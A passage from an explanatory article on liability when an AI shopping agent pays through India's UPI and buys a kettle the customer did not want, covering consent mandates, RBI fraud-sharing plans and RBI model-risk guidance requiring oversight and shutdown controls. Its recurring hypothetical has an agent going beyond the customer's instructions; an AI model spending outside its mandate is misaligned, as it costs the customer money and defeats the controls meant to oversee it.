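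The company's terms of service may still limit what the customer can recover. Barry, in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, reports that major providers' terms for businesses disclaim the accuracy of outputs and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. If the same cap applied to consumers, someone using a free assistant could recover nothing. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 allows consumers to challenge unfair contract terms, but few would do so over a purchase as small as a ₹750 kettle.

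If the AI company were the customer's legal agent, the Contract Act would probably let the customer keep the food and reject only the kettle, because the kettle has its own price on the bill. Returning the kettle to the grocer for a refund would usually be much simpler. The harder cases involve goods that people can't return, such as fresh food or a concert ticket for the wrong night.

### Can the customer prevent, pause and reverse the purchase?

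Charoenwong proposes judging any system for payments by AI agents by whether the customer can prevent, pause and reverse an agent's purchase. UPI's existing features do best on pausing and worst on reversal.

- **Prevent:** UPI Circle can block a payment that is too large, but not a kettle. A Reserve Pay block of ₹1,100 would have stopped this order because the total was too high, although the agent could still have bought the kettle on its own.
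- **Pause:** The customer can withdraw the agent's delegation to stop further purchases. It is unclear whether the RBI's proposed stop switch would do the same.
- **Reverse:** The published rules give the customer no clear right to reverse a payment that the bank considers authorised. They depend on the grocer's returns policy or on a complaint against one of the companies.

More controls could weaken a customer's claim, because a bank might argue that someone who could have set a lower limit, but didn't, was negligent. The RBI's examples of negligence don't include this, but the list is open-ended. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026), an editorial on the RBI's proposed controls, argues that banks must remain accountable for preventing fraud and compensating victims.

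### Who should pay for the kettle?

Amazon Pay's Nirav Kamdar told the October conference that liability has to rest with a person or with the regulated company for which the agent acts, not with the agent itself, Lukka reports. Kamdar would hold customers responsible if they fail to state their intentions or set suitable safeguards. If a customer gives clear consent and the agent goes beyond it, the regulated company could bear the loss.

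Visa's Rishi Chhabra said that the existing rules were written for humans and that the industry would have to establish who is responsible, but he did not propose how to divide liability. *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (Rai, 2026) reports that Chhabra also wanted transactions to be traceable from start to finish. That would at least make it easier to apply whichever rule India chooses.

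Sakhuja wants a default chain of liability before agentic payments become common. If the mandate clearly allowed the purchase, ordinary consumer rules would apply. If the agent went outside the mandate, the customer should not bear the loss just because they worded it broadly. If the agent's actions are ambiguous, the company that designed or deployed it should be clearly responsible.

Kamdar and Sakhuja would both protect a customer who had written "food only", but they would probably disagree about one who had written "get whatever the kitchen needs". Kamdar might blame the customer for the vague instruction, while Sakhuja would hold the agent's provider responsible.

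Sakhuja's rule seems better for small household purchases. The provider sees many vague instructions and can program the agent to ask before it buys an appliance, whereas most customers can't foresee every misunderstanding. But the rule gives customers less reason to be careful, and some might later claim they meant something narrower. A reasonable compromise would make the provider liable if it failed to ask an obvious question, and the customer liable if they had answered it.

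The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, takes a position closer to Sakhuja's. In a guide reported on 30 October, DSCI found that companies with close control over their AI systems can't easily blame outsiders when something goes wrong, according to Rising Kashmir's summary. This fits a company that runs its own shopping assistant, but it is less clear how it would apply to a small developer that builds an agent on another company's model.

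Forkast describes a proposed framework called "liability follows control", in which banks would be responsible for authentication failures and payment companies for execution failures. In the kettle example, the same principle would make whoever controls the agent's choices responsible. Frontier India makes a similar argument and adds that consumers should have one responsible point of contact, while the companies divide the cost among themselves. In a ₹1,850 dispute, having a single contact might help the customer more than a perfect division of liability.

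Kamdar's approach also requires a regulated company behind every agent. Amazon Pay could be that company for its own agent. OpenAI is not a bank, so the most natural candidate for ChatGPT under UPI Circle is the secondary PSP bank. That bank would probably want a contract requiring OpenAI to cover the bank's losses, and might refuse to connect a small developer that couldn't afford to cover them.

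### Sharing fraud losses between banks

The RBI's *Payments Vision 2028* (2026) explains that the existing framework for payment fraud makes only the issuer bank liable. The RBI plans to explore a "shared responsibility framework" in which the issuer bank and the beneficiary's bank would jointly bear losses from unauthorised payments. It hopes this would give both banks a reason to prevent fraud and to act quickly together.

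If a thief used the agent to pay a fake grocery shop, an equal split, for example, would cost each bank ₹925. The RBI has not proposed a ratio. Sharing the loss makes sense here because the beneficiary's bank accepted the fake shop as a customer and may be able to freeze the money.

It makes less sense for the kettle, because the payment went to a genuine grocer and neither bank could have detected the mistake. The proposal also covers only unauthorised payments, so someone would first have to decide whether the agent's purchase was unauthorised. And it would divide the loss only between banks, leaving out the company whose software made the choice.

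### The RBI's December guidance on AI models

On 3 December 2026 the RBI issued its final *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management*. It holds regulated firms accountable for the outcomes of the models they use, including models built by other companies. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* quotes the text as covering any regulated entity "acquiring, using, or relying on" a third-party model. If the supplier doesn't disclose enough information, the firm must identify and reduce the resulting risks.

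Firms that can't see a model's design or training data may test it in other ways, such as comparing its outputs with set benchmarks. *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) reports additional safeguards for AI that can start and carry out actions, including human oversight and verification of outputs. Firms also need a way to override or shut down their models, and a complaints process for models that deal with consumers.

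The text is guidance, and the RBI has set no deadline for adopting it. It is also less prescriptive than the June draft. According to DSCI's *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), the draft required supplier contracts to include audit rights and required firms to assess how suppliers' updates to important AI models would affect them. The final version does not prescribe uniform standards for such contracts. A regulated firm using an agent would still be responsible for the effects of an update that changed how the agent shops.

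Whether the guidance covers a shopping agent depends on who provides the agent. If a bank uses a Google model to build an agent into its own app, the bank is accountable for the kettle purchase and could not simply refer the customer to Google.

If the customer chooses ChatGPT and links it through UPI Circle, the issuer bank only processes a payment request. The guidance probably does not make it responsible for the agent's choice, because it has neither acquired the model nor used it to make a decision. The secondary PSP bank is a closer case because it has investigated the software and connects it to UPI, so it is arguably "relying on" the model. However, it relies on the agent to send valid requests, not to choose groceries well.

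An agent that the customer runs at home, such as OpenClaw, is even further outside the guidance. The bank would still be accountable for its own fraud detection model if that model failed to flag an agent that placed 40 orders in a night.

The guidance probably does not cover the AI company in any of these cases. The RBI's June draft (2026) lists eleven kinds of regulated entity, including banks, non-bank lenders and credit information companies, but not AI companies or payment system operators such as NPCI. A bank that offers its own carefully supervised agent may therefore take on more responsibility than one that only lets customers link an outside agent, which could discourage banks from offering agents.

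The RBI could eventually regulate some of these companies directly. In *Payments Vision 2028*, it plans to examine businesses that play a critical role in digital payments, as well as online marketplaces and centralised platforms, and to regulate them if necessary. The document doesn't mention AI assistants, but one that made millions of payments a day might qualify. NPCI could act sooner by requiring AI companies, as a condition of registration, to agree to keep records of instructions and to refund purchases that clearly violated those instructions.
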